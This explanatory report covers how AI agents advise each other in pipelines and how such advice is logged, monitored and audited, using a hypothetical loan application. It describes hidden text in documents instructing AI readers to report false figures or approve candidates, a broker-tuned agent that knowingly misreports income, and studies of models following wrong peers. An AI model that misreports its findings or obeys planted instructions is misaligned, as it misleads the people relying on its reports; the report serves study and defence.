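# Monitoring and auditing the advice AI systems give each other

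## What it means for one AI system to advise another

Organisations increasingly divide an automated decision among several AI systems. One system reads the documents, another checks them, another recommends what to do, and a person or another system acts on the recommendation. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that continue a given text by predicting one small piece at a time. One model advises another when it makes a recommendation that the other uses in reaching a decision.

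The person responsible for a decision often sees only the result. *Trustworthy agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how Claude hands parts of a programming task to copies of itself, and says that this raises new questions about how users can understand and steer the work.

### Agents and the ways they reach each other

An agent is an AI model given a role, tools and memory so that it can carry out steps of a task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trip, for which a chatbot can write the travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. A pipeline is a set of agents whose outputs feed one another and end in a decision or action. The adviser is the agent that makes a recommendation, and the receiver is the agent that reads it before deciding or passing it on. In a long pipeline,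 most agents are both advisers and receivers.

Some pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents (its subagents) and collects their results. An orchestrator can have a lot of control over the work but very little access to it. In the test environment of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator chooses the subagents, sets the scope of their work and decides whose answer to adopt, but it has access only to the user's request, the list of available agents, the evidence they return and some session history. It cannot open the files the subagents worked on, so all its information about the work comes from their reports.

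Agents reach each other through messages and through shared state, which is any memory, file, cache or database that one agent can write and another can read. A message goes to a particular agent at a particular time, while a note in shared state can change a decision weeks after the agent that wrote it has finished. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count both as forms of interaction, along with collective decisions such as votes and the delegation of actions. Because they define these systems by interaction, two agents that run on the same underlying model still count as two. Companies have begun to standardise how agents communicate, which helps messages arrive but doesn't affect whether they are correct. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol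 (2025) connects them to each other.

### A loan pipeline

Suppose Dana asks a lender for £18,000 to buy a van. Repayments would be £600 a month, and the lender doesn't allow repayments to exceed a quarter of monthly income. An income agent reads her bank statements, a credit agent reads her borrowing history, and a fraud agent looks for forged or inconsistent documents. A summariser turns their reports into one page. A recommender reads that page and writes "approve" or "refuse" with a sentence of reasons, and a loan officer signs.

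Researchers have built systems much like this, though their papers are not evidence of how banks lend today. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates underwriting with a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, followed by a review stage. *MASCA* (2025) uses one layer for the initial assessment and another to weigh risk against reward, and tests this two-layer design on a standard set of German credit records.

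How much does the income report matter to Dana's result? Influence, as the word is used here, is the change in a receiver's decision that would disappear if someone removed the advice or replaced it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same page can produce different decisions on different runs, and the useful quantity is a difference in rates:

influence = P(refuse | report as sent) − P(refuse | report removed or replaced)

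If the recommender refuses Dana in 80 of 100 runs with the original income report and in 15 of 100 with a corrected one, the original's influence relative to the correction is 0.65. Deleting the report could give a very different number, because the recommender may refuse anyone whose income is missing. A figure for influence therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the advice. Yang and colleagues ask for such comparisons before anyone blames a failure on the interaction between agents, since one agent working alone might have failed in the same way.

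Two special cases are conformity, in which a model abandons its own answer because other agents gave a different one, and a cascade, in which each agent in a sequence follows earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence.

### How one model's words enter another's input

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role. The roles are system for OpenAI, developer for whoever builds the application, user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for what some other program returns. The application sets each message's role. Software then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model continues that sequence.

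When the income agent finishes with "Monthly income £3,000, from twelve months of statements", the pipeline's program copies that sentence into a new message, adds the credit and fraud agents' reports, puts the summariser's standing instructions at the top, and runs the summariser on the result. The summariser does not receive the bank statements unless the program copies them too, nor any doubts that the income agent did not write down. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) lists what typically survives such a handoff when an agent has searched the web: the query, the results, the final answer, and perhaps a confidence score or a sentence about uncertainty. The next component cannot directly recover whether the query was good or whether the answer depends on one weak source.

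One AI system can send another four kinds of content, which the receiving model processes as tokens but should treat differently. The receiver should weigh advice, such as "refuse, the repayments look too high", and may reject it. An instruction, such as the lender's quarter-of-income rule, binds the receiver. Raw data, such as a bank statement, contains no recommendation or instruction. Delegated authority, such as "you may approve loans under £5,000 without referral", gives the receiver a new power to act. Engineers can partly enforce delegated authority outside the text, through passwords and tool permissions. OpenAI requires an assistant that delegates work to keep every subagent within the scope the user agreed.

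Developers try to keep advice separate from instructions with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that settles whose instruction prevails in a conflict. In OpenAI's October 2025 version, tool messages, assistant messages and quoted text have no authority by default, while unquoted plain text in a user message counts as an instruction from the user. A programmer who pastes a credit agent's "refuse this applicant" unquoted into a user message therefore turns advice into an instruction. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so they should generally follow its instructions. The orchestrator should treat what they send back as information, even where it contains commands.

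These documents describe what the companies intend, and models depart from it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) conflicting instructions on small matters such as file formats and which tool to call first. They kept the wording fixed and varied only each instruction's position and label. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models followed the earlier one in between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were split across two messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The exact rates may not carry over to a loan pipeline, but the order in which a program pastes its reports deserves more suspicion than it gets. The models almost never mentioned the conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that picked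 a side in a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged.

A model can also become less likely to follow an instruction as more exchanges come after it. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. The model kept to the English-only rule 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the instructions conflicted, it was right in nearly every case, which suggests that it could find the rule but failed to apply it while doing another task.

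Security officials doubt that anyone can fully fix this. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions, "only ever ‘next token’". Security experts use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers, and NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

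Some researchers are trying to build the division between instructions and data into models. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation and a way to measure it. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model so that it rotates the lists of numbers that represent data tokens, which gives data a different form from instructions. But whether a text counts as data or as an instruction depends on the task. Kariyappa and Suh use the example of an email from someone asking when a product will launch. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it implies a request to act if the user wants the inbox answered.

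Advice would remain a problem even if AI systems could perfectly separate instructions from data. Advice counts as data because the receiver doesn't have to obey it, but its purpose is to change what the receiver does. A recommender could avoid being misled by the income agent by ignoring it, but the recommender would then be useless.

### Four ways advice shapes a decision unseen

A false claim is the simplest of these. Dana earns £3,000 a month, so the £600 repayment is 20% of her income and she should pass the lender's rule. But the income agent overlooks one of her accounts and reports £2,000, which makes the repayment 30%. The summariser copies the figure, and the recommender applies the rule correctly and refuses her. Every step after the first is sound, so the loan officer reads a coherent argument based on the wrong income.

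A selective report can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the credit agent writes that Dana missed three payments in two years, but leaves out that she missed them all in one spring, when she was in hospital, and cleared the debt that summer. Someone who checked each sentence of the report against the credit file would find no errors. Yang and colleagues include this among the ways individually safe agents fail together, since truthful reports can steer a group towards a false belief.

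The third way is for a caveat to go missing in a summary. The fraud agent writes, "The address differs from the one on the credit file. Do not decide until someone has confirmed it." The summariser writes, "Minor address discrepancy noted." *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of loss by first confirming that the earlier agent had caught a problem, then varying only the handoff that the acting agent received. It describes how a requirement that must be met before action turns into a remark that the next agent may acknowledge and set aside. The change is hard to spot because the summary still mentions the problem. A summary can also drop uncertainty. If the income agent's "about £2,000, second account missing" becomes "£2,000", later agents have no reason to treat the figure as tentative, a danger that *LProp* (2026) describes for agents that work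 through many steps.

Finally, an option may never reach the person who could choose it. Suppose Dana does earn £2,000 a month. A loan of £18,000 then breaks the rule, but one of £12,000 on the same terms would cost £400 a month, a fifth of her income, and might buy a decent second-hand van. The credit agent mentions this to the recommender, but the recommender's form only has room for "approve" or "refuse", so it refuses. The refusal is correct for the £18,000 loan, but the officer who signs it never learns about the smaller one. Attaching a confidence score would not help because, as *LProp* argues, a score passed on by itself does not convey the alternatives behind it.

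### Error and manipulation

Suppose the summariser receives "Monthly income £3,000, verified" when Dana earns £2,000. The income agent could have made an honest mistake by counting transfers between her own accounts as wages.

An outsider may also have hidden instructions in the bank statement, in white text, for any AI reader to report £3,000. The Record, a security news site, describes the same trick in recruitment, where a CV contains hidden instructions for the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. In such cases, the agent passes on the manipulation but has no stake in it.

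The adviser itself can also be the source of manipulation. Suppose a broker supplies the income agent, earns a fee on every approved loan and has tuned the agent to increase approvals. The agent finds an income of £2,000 in the statements but reports £3,000. This is manipulation whether or not a model can intend anything, because the agent had the right figure and its training or standing instructions biased the report towards a particular result.

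Others classify these cases differently. OpenAI separates execution errors from misaligned goals, and puts being misled by a third party in the second group. Yang and colleagues sort attackers by position: outside the system, at the user's keyboard, in control of a participating agent, or in control of shared machinery such as the coordinator or the database. This report still counts an attacker who takes over the income agent as an outsider, although the false information comes from a trusted member. It keeps error and the two kinds of manipulation separate because their remedies differ. A second reading of the statements may catch an honest mistake, but it will not help against hidden text if the second reader also obeys that text. The sensible response to the broker's agent is to stop using it.

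The message alone is not enough to tell which case it was, and even the agent's written reasoning can mislead. In one test by Kariyappa and Suh, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing a secret code, but the model then printed the code when the user asked it to turn its instructions into pseudocode. There was no sign of a motive for the contradiction. If the broker's agent's advice leaned the same way across hundreds of applicants, that would be better evidence against the agent than one contradiction.

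### Logging, monitoring and auditing

A log is the stored record of what happened, including messages, inputs, actions and decisions. For Dana, it would need at least the full text of each report with its sender, recipient and time. When the entries of one run are linked to show which steps depended on which, they form a trace. Provenance is the narrower record of where one claim, such as the £2,000, came from and of each change to it on the way to the decision.

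Monitoring means checking exchanges while the pipeline runs to see whether something is going wrong and whether to stop it. The monitor may be a person or a program, and it might hold Dana's application when "do not decide" turns into "noted". Yang and colleagues point out that such a defence can act only on what it can observe, and that it can prevent a harm only by acting before the harm becomes irreversible. A monitor that reads only the recommender's output would never see the fraud agent's warning, and an alarm raised after the lender has paid out the £18,000 would be too late to stop the payment.

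An audit checks records against a stated standard to determine whether what happened was acceptable. It is usually done after the run, by an auditor who did not build the pipeline. The standard matters as much as the records. If it requires only that every refusal follow from the quarter-of-income rule, Dana's refusal on £2,000 passes regardless of any smaller loan. Attribution, which often follows a failed audit, means identifying the agent and the step that caused the bad outcome.

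The four failures differ in how easily an auditor can detect them from a log. Comparing the fraud agent's report with the summary exposes the lost caveat. Detecting the false income figure and the selective credit report requires checking the bank statements and the credit file, which the log may not contain. The omission of the £12,000 loan is the hardest to detect. If the credit agent mentioned the loan, a patient auditor can find where it was left out, but if no agent ever wrote it down, the auditor has to know already what the lender could have offered.

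## What theory says about errors passed between advisers

An auditor who finds the wrong income in Dana's file has not necessarily found the reason she was refused. The recommender might have refused her anyway because of the three missed payments. To find out, the auditor has to compare the actual decision with the one the recommender would have made if given different advice.

### Comparing decisions with and without the advice

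In the earlier example, correcting Dana's income report cut her refusals from 80 in 100 runs to 15, an influence of 0.65. If deleting the report left 60 refusals, its influence by removal would be 0.20. Replacing the report with a corrected one isolates the effect of the mistake, so it is the better test of whether the mistake caused Dana's refusal.

Models also change their answers on a second look, without any advice. To separate this effect from the effect of advice, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three copies of a model through rounds of debate, then through the same number of rounds in which each copy saw only its own earlier answer. They also tested answers and reasoning separately. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, another agent's bare answer multiplied the odds of that answer, against the model's own earlier one, by about 1.8. The other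 agent's reasoning, without its final answer line, multiplied them by about 3.7. Presenting another agent's text as the model's own previous opinion moved the odds towards that text by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.7 across three models. A replacement test therefore has to keep the sender's label fixed, or it will measure the effect of the label as well as the content.

Testing one report at a time can also miss errors when two reports are wrong. Suppose the fraud agent wrongly flags Dana's documents as well, and the recommender refuses anyone with either a low income or a fraud flag. Correcting only one of the errors doesn't change the decision, so each has an influence of zero, but correcting both gets her the loan. To catch this, the auditor would have to test combinations of reports, and there are 32 combinations for five reports and more than a million for twenty. The auditor can also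 replay the decision only if the log kept everything the recommender read. Yang and colleagues add that some failures, such as collusion, consist of a relation between agents, so a test that removes the relation leaves nothing to compare.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Dana's lender might try to catch income errors by asking three agents to read her bank statements instead of one. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

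0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three agents take their figures from the same software, and are wrong exactly when it is, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single agent.

Dependence between advisers reduces the value of unanimity even more. Suppose someone starts from even odds and hears three advisers agree, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If the advisers are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.512 and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.008. The odds are 64 to 1, which justifies 98.5% confidence. If all three rely on a single source, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Partial dependence is enough to cause most of this loss. If the advisers copy one source in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, their agreement gives odds of only 6.3 to 1, or 86%.

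Advisers can fail together without copying each other. Suppose four applications in five are easy, and each adviser gets 95% of those right. The rest involve an unusual kind of payslip, and each adviser gets only 20% of those right. Each adviser is then right 80% of the time overall, and their errors are independent within each kind of case. But a majority vote of three is right just 81.5% of the time, because it is usually wrong about the unusual payslips. Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately produced versions of a program can fail together.

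Batra and colleagues express dependence as an effective number of voters. For three agents it is

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated, which gives three voters, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together, which gives one. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where the agents had first disagreed, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that saw only their own answers were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

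The shorter, three-round debates were about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers for two of the three models, and showed no clear gain for the third. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the control. The models were small and each group consisted of copies of one model, so agents in a mixed group might stay more independent. Still, agreement among three agents after a discussion gives a loan officer little more evidence than one agent's opinion.

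### Cascades

When agents advise in sequence, each gets one turn and may see what earlier agents recommended but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people in this position. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right with probability p, and chooses between two options after seeing all the earlier choices but none of the earlier evidence.

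Suppose p is 0.7 and any agent facing a tie follows its own evidence. The first agent follows its evidence, and so does the second, whose evidence either agrees with the first choice or creates a tie. If the first two choices match, the third agent knows of two pieces of evidence on that side and has at most one on the other, so it should follow the first two regardless of its own evidence. Its choice then gives the fourth agent no new information, so the fourth and every later agent are in the same position as the third. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

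The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split otherwise. Since a split restarts the process, the share of cascades that are wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

In the 1992 model, people who face a tie toss a coin instead. That raises the share to 24.7%, because one piece of misleading evidence and an unlucky toss are enough to start a wrong cascade. The tie rule makes a large difference, and a language model has no stated rule for ties.

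Each agent is sensible to follow the others, because the error rate is then 15.5%, compared with 30% for an agent working alone. But adding agents stops helping. A thousand agents in sequence are right 84.5% of the time, about as often as a vote among five independent agents (83.7%), while a vote among eleven would be right 92% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a sequence in which everyone sees the earlier evidence as well as the earlier choices. In that case, the evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right choice.

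Language models can easily pass on their evidence, which should make cascades easier to prevent among them than among people. But they may not meet two other assumptions of the cascade model. One is that each agent's private evidence is independent, and two agents built on the same language model may misread a document in the same way. The other is that each agent gives earlier choices the right weight. If every agent after the first simply defers to the one before it, the whole sequence is wrong 30% of the time. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found that groups of language models generally herded more than people had in a similar earlier experiment, which suggests that agents are more likely to defer too much than too little.

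A wrong cascade looks far stronger in a log than it is. The auditor sees ten agents recommending refusal, but only the first two choices carried any evidence, so one verified payslip could be enough to overturn all ten.

### What a summary loses

Suppose the fraud agent's warning about Dana's address has to pass through five handoffs, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it. The warning then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of reaching the end. To raise that to 95%, each handoff would have to keep about 99% of warnings. If 100 of 1,000 applications start with a warning, about 23 of them lose it. Together with the 900 that never had one, 923 applications arrive without a warning, and the chance that any one of these started with a warning is about 2.5%.

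This calculation assumes that each handoff loses warnings independently. Summarisers that run on the same model may all drop the same kinds of warning. At the extreme, the first handoff drops 5% of warnings and the later ones drop nothing more, so 95% get through. That is more than would get through if the losses were independent, but the losses affect the same kind of applicant every time.

No later agent can repair the loss from the summary alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let X be the fraud agent's report, Y the summary, and Z whatever a later agent writes after reading the summary. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

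I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the summariser writes "Minor address discrepancy noted" both for harmless typos and for addresses that someone must confirm, a later agent may know how common each is. It can't know which one Dana's file contained. Using a more capable model for the later step will not help.

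The inequality applies only when a later agent gets all its information about the original documents from the summary. An agent that can also open the fraud report isn't bound by this limit, so attaching the originals to a summary is a remedy. Summaries can still be useful, because the inequality concerns how much information a text contains, not how well a reader can use it. A model may do better with one accurate page than with 200 pages of bank statements.

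Handoffs can also weaken bad advice. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three commercial models judged in turn whether voters should recall an official in Taiwan, each passing on only its stance and a reason. Planted comments shifted the judgement of a model that read them. When the later models did not see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. It shrank less when every model saw them. Giving later models the original material is therefore a risk when an attacker wrote it.

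### How many faulty members a group can survive

Computer scientists have long studied groups in which some members may do anything, including telling different lies to different colleagues. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, where the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

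Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the second lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With four generals, the lieutenants can withstand one traitor by comparing what they heard and taking the majority. A group needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m traitors, so fewer than a third may be traitors. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said.

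The bound is relevant only when several agents do the same job, so counting the agents in Dana's pipeline is not enough to apply it. One faulty agent in five is less than a third, but if the faulty one is the income agent, no other agent reads the bank statements.

Even then, the proof assumes that messages arrive as sent, that receivers know who sent them, and that they can detect a missing message. A summariser between two agents breaks the first assumption, and hidden text that imitates another agent's report can break the second. The proof also assumes that loyal generals carry out the procedure correctly. Lamport and colleagues reason that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case nobody could call either plan bad. This reasoning assumes that the loyal generals don't all make the same mistake.

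He and Yu object that agents can identify themselves properly, follow the voting rules and answer on time, and still approve something invalid together. Suppose seven agents vote on loans and approval takes five votes. Seven agents are enough to withstand two traitors, but if three honest agents misread an application in the same way, the traitors can supply the other two votes needed to approve it. Requiring six votes would prevent this, but the traitors could then block every sound application by not voting. He and Yu propose using tests to estimate how many honest agents are likely to back the same invalid decision, and setting the threshold accordingly.

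*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts honest mistakes as faults, on the grounds that other agents cannot tell a mistake from an attack. But fewer than a third of the agents must be faulty in each decision, so an average error rate below a third is not enough. Seven agents can tolerate two faults, but if each is independently wrong 20% of the time, more than two are wrong in 14.8% of cases. With 31 agents, which can tolerate ten faults, the bound fails in 3.3% of cases. If all the agents err together, it fails in 20% of cases however many there are. Giving them different prompts may not help much, since they can still share the biases of their model family, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out.

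The number of faulty agents can also change during a run, as agents create others or pass on an infection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language models, partly for this reason and partly because the models' outputs are random. However, Lamport and colleagues let traitors behave in any way, so randomness is a problem only when it affects the agents that the group relies on.

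Experiments disagree about how many faulty agents a group can tolerate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single faulty agent was enough to prevent consensus among small language models, mostly because the group failed to settle on any value rather than because it settled on a corrupted one. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents solving school mathematics problems tolerated up to six malicious members in seven. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent can check a mathematics answer for itself, whereas the agents in the first study had to agree on a number when none of them had a reason to prefer one. The second result does not refute the bound, because the bound covers every strategy a traitor could use and the experiment tested only some of them.

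### A claimed limit on accountability

If an error can come from a whole group, it may be unclear who should answer for it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. The theorem covers groups with a feedback loop that includes both a person and an AI agent. It doesn't cover Dana's pipeline, which runs one way. It would if the loan officer could send a file back to the summariser, and the new page then went to the recommender and back to the officer.

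Tibebu and Shemtaga impose four requirements on the division:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome may bear a share of responsibility.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to one.

They score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if Λ is the lowest score in the loop, no member can foresee the outcome with probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9. In general, the shares total less than 1 whenever Λ exceeds 1 − 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of members in the smallest such loop.

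The arithmetic is right, but the premises are weak. The cap of 1 − Λ depends on the assumption that an agent's actions are unpredictable when its reasons are private. But if a recommender refuses 90% of applicants for reasons nobody can follow, anyone can still predict a refusal with 90% confidence. An intermediate bound in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's overall frequency, but the final bound omits it without justification.

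The proof also needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such outcomes exist because changing an outsider's action doesn't change the rules insiders follow. But it does change the information insiders apply those rules to. The income agent is outside the officer's loop, yet its £2,000 can change what everyone inside decides.

The requirements can conflict even without any AI. Suppose an officer approves a loan with a 10% chance of default, and the borrower defaults after their employer closes. The officer could foresee this with probability 0.1 and so can bear at most a tenth of the responsibility, but the shares must add up to one. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that one-way systems always allow an acceptable division, but their method works only if the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least one. People do not usually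 cap responsibility like this, and would blame a driver who runs a red light for the crash even if a crash was unlikely.

Two further assumptions fit language models poorly. The theorem treats each agent's behaviour as a weighted mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, but a trained network is not divided into those parts. It also requires every feedback loop to settle into one stable outcome, which the groups in *Can AI Agents Agree?* often failed to do. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only their model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

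They also conclude that no amount of transparency or auditing can restore accountability while autonomy stays above the threshold. This is partly true by definition. If a log lets the officer see what the recommender believed, the recommender's beliefs become less independent of the officer's, so under the theory the log reduces autonomy. The log would still make it easier for the officer to catch the false £2,000 before signing.

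## Experiments on whether models follow wrong advice from other models

The calculations about votes and cascades don't show how often a language model gives up a correct answer because other agents disagree with it. Researchers measure this with a method from social psychology. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. People repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of these trials, although the right one was easy to see.

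### Answering twice

In the version for language models, a model first answers a question alone. Researchers then show it answers attributed to several peers and ask the question again. They usually write the peer answers themselves instead of collecting them from other models, putting lines such as "I go with (B)" in the prompt, so they can control how many peers agree and whether those peers are right.

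A harmful revision changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to a right one. Each rate has its own denominator:

harmful revision rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)

beneficial revision rate = P(final answer right | first answer wrong)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone. After seeing its peers' answers, it changes 20 of those 80 to wrong answers and corrects 10 of the other 20. Its harmful revision rate is 25% and its beneficial revision rate is 50%, but its score falls from 80 to 70. A given harmful revision rate removes more right answers when the model starts with more of them.

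### Misleading a model and correcting it

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open-weight models 2,500 questions from seven sets, including logic puzzles, school science and common misconceptions. Each model answered a question, then saw the answers of six named peers without their reasons. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In a second condition, all six gave the right answer, and in a third, all six gave the same wrong answer.

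Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision only from 32.7% to 51.5%, and Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The averages combine models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
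|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen followed almost any unanimous group, while Gemma hardly changed its answers. Contrary to the main result, unanimity raised Mistral's beneficial revisions more than its harmful ones, by 15.5 points compared with 9.6.

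The choice of baseline also exaggerates the gap. Half of the baseline peers already backed the right answer, so replacing them with six right peers changes less than replacing them with six wrong ones. A fairer comparison uses only the questions the models had first got wrong. On those, they switched to a unanimous right answer 52.7% of the time and to a unanimous wrong answer 56.8% of the time. (The first figure differs slightly from 51.5% because it includes runs in which one peer had a job title.) So these models followed a unanimous group about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which is still concerning but less striking than the paper's title suggests.

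When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, so some of the revisions had little to do with what the peers believed. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* uses this condition to rule out prompt length as an explanation for its main results, but these changes may also reflect models' tendency to change their answers when they reconsider them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) attributes most of the conformity in such tests to something other than a speaker.

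### Why another study found much less conformity

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model faced seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer, and the researchers scored only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. On average, models adopted the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. Among the six models that solved at least 70% of the questions unaided, the figure was 10.4%, compared with 32% for Asch's participants.

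The comparison with people is rough because Asch's participants had to contradict a room full of people aloud, and most of the questions the models answered were about science or logic rather than comparing lines. On the line task, five of the twelve models conformed more than 32% of the time.

The contrast with Qu and colleagues is harder to explain, because the two studies share three models. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers in the Qu study, while no model except the smallest Llama conformed more than 16.9% of the time in the Soffer study. The studies also share three question sets, so different questions can't be the whole explanation. Different scoring can't be the whole explanation either. Qu and colleagues count any wrong final answer, while Soffer and colleagues count only the answer the peers gave, but other valid options made up just 4.4% of the responses in the Soffer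 study.

The most likely cause is that the two studies prompted the models differently. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation, added the peers' answers and asked the same question again, which can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation containing the question and the peers' answers, so the model didn't see its earlier answer. They also told it to be precise and confident. Qu and colleagues asked for a confidence score with every answer, and *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a study of persuasive conversations with six models, found that asking for such scores made models easier to persuade. Neither conformity study varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is still a guess.

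On this reading the findings don't conflict. The higher figures measure how often a model withdraws an answer it has already given, and the lower ones measure how often peers sway a model that hasn't answered yet. Dana's recommender reads all the reports before it decides, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to it. The higher figures suit a debate, or a review in which an agent gives an answer and other agents then object.

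How often models follow wrong advice also depends on the questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models against four peers that agreed on a wrong answer. Among questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% in MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 54.8% in GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0% in SimpleQA (short factual questions). Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. But even among answers the models had kept when one peer was wrong, they switched on 14.7% in MMLU and 34.4% in GPQA when faced with four.

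More accurate models conformed less on MMLU, while size made no difference. On SimpleQA, models conformed most often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%), which, like a monthly income, they had no way to work out.

### Titles, groups and dissenters

Pipelines often give agents titles, and a title can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is good. When Qu and colleagues gave one of six unanimous peers a title such as "research director", harmful revision rose from 62.9% to 65.0% and beneficial revision from 51.5% to 54.0%. The title therefore made right and wrong answers slightly more persuasive, by about the same amount.

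Raising the number of titled peers from one to five had a much larger effect. Revisions towards the answer those peers endorsed rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always backed the opposing answer, so each added title also moved one vote to the endorsed answer, which had a five-to-one majority by the end. The result shows that whether the endorsed answer was right made little difference to the models' revisions, but it can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers.

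Soffer and colleagues kept the number of peers fixed and changed only the prompt's description of them, which the models had no way to check. Conformity to a wrong majority rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when the peers were described as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and fell to 6.2% when they were described as not safety-aligned or safety-audited.

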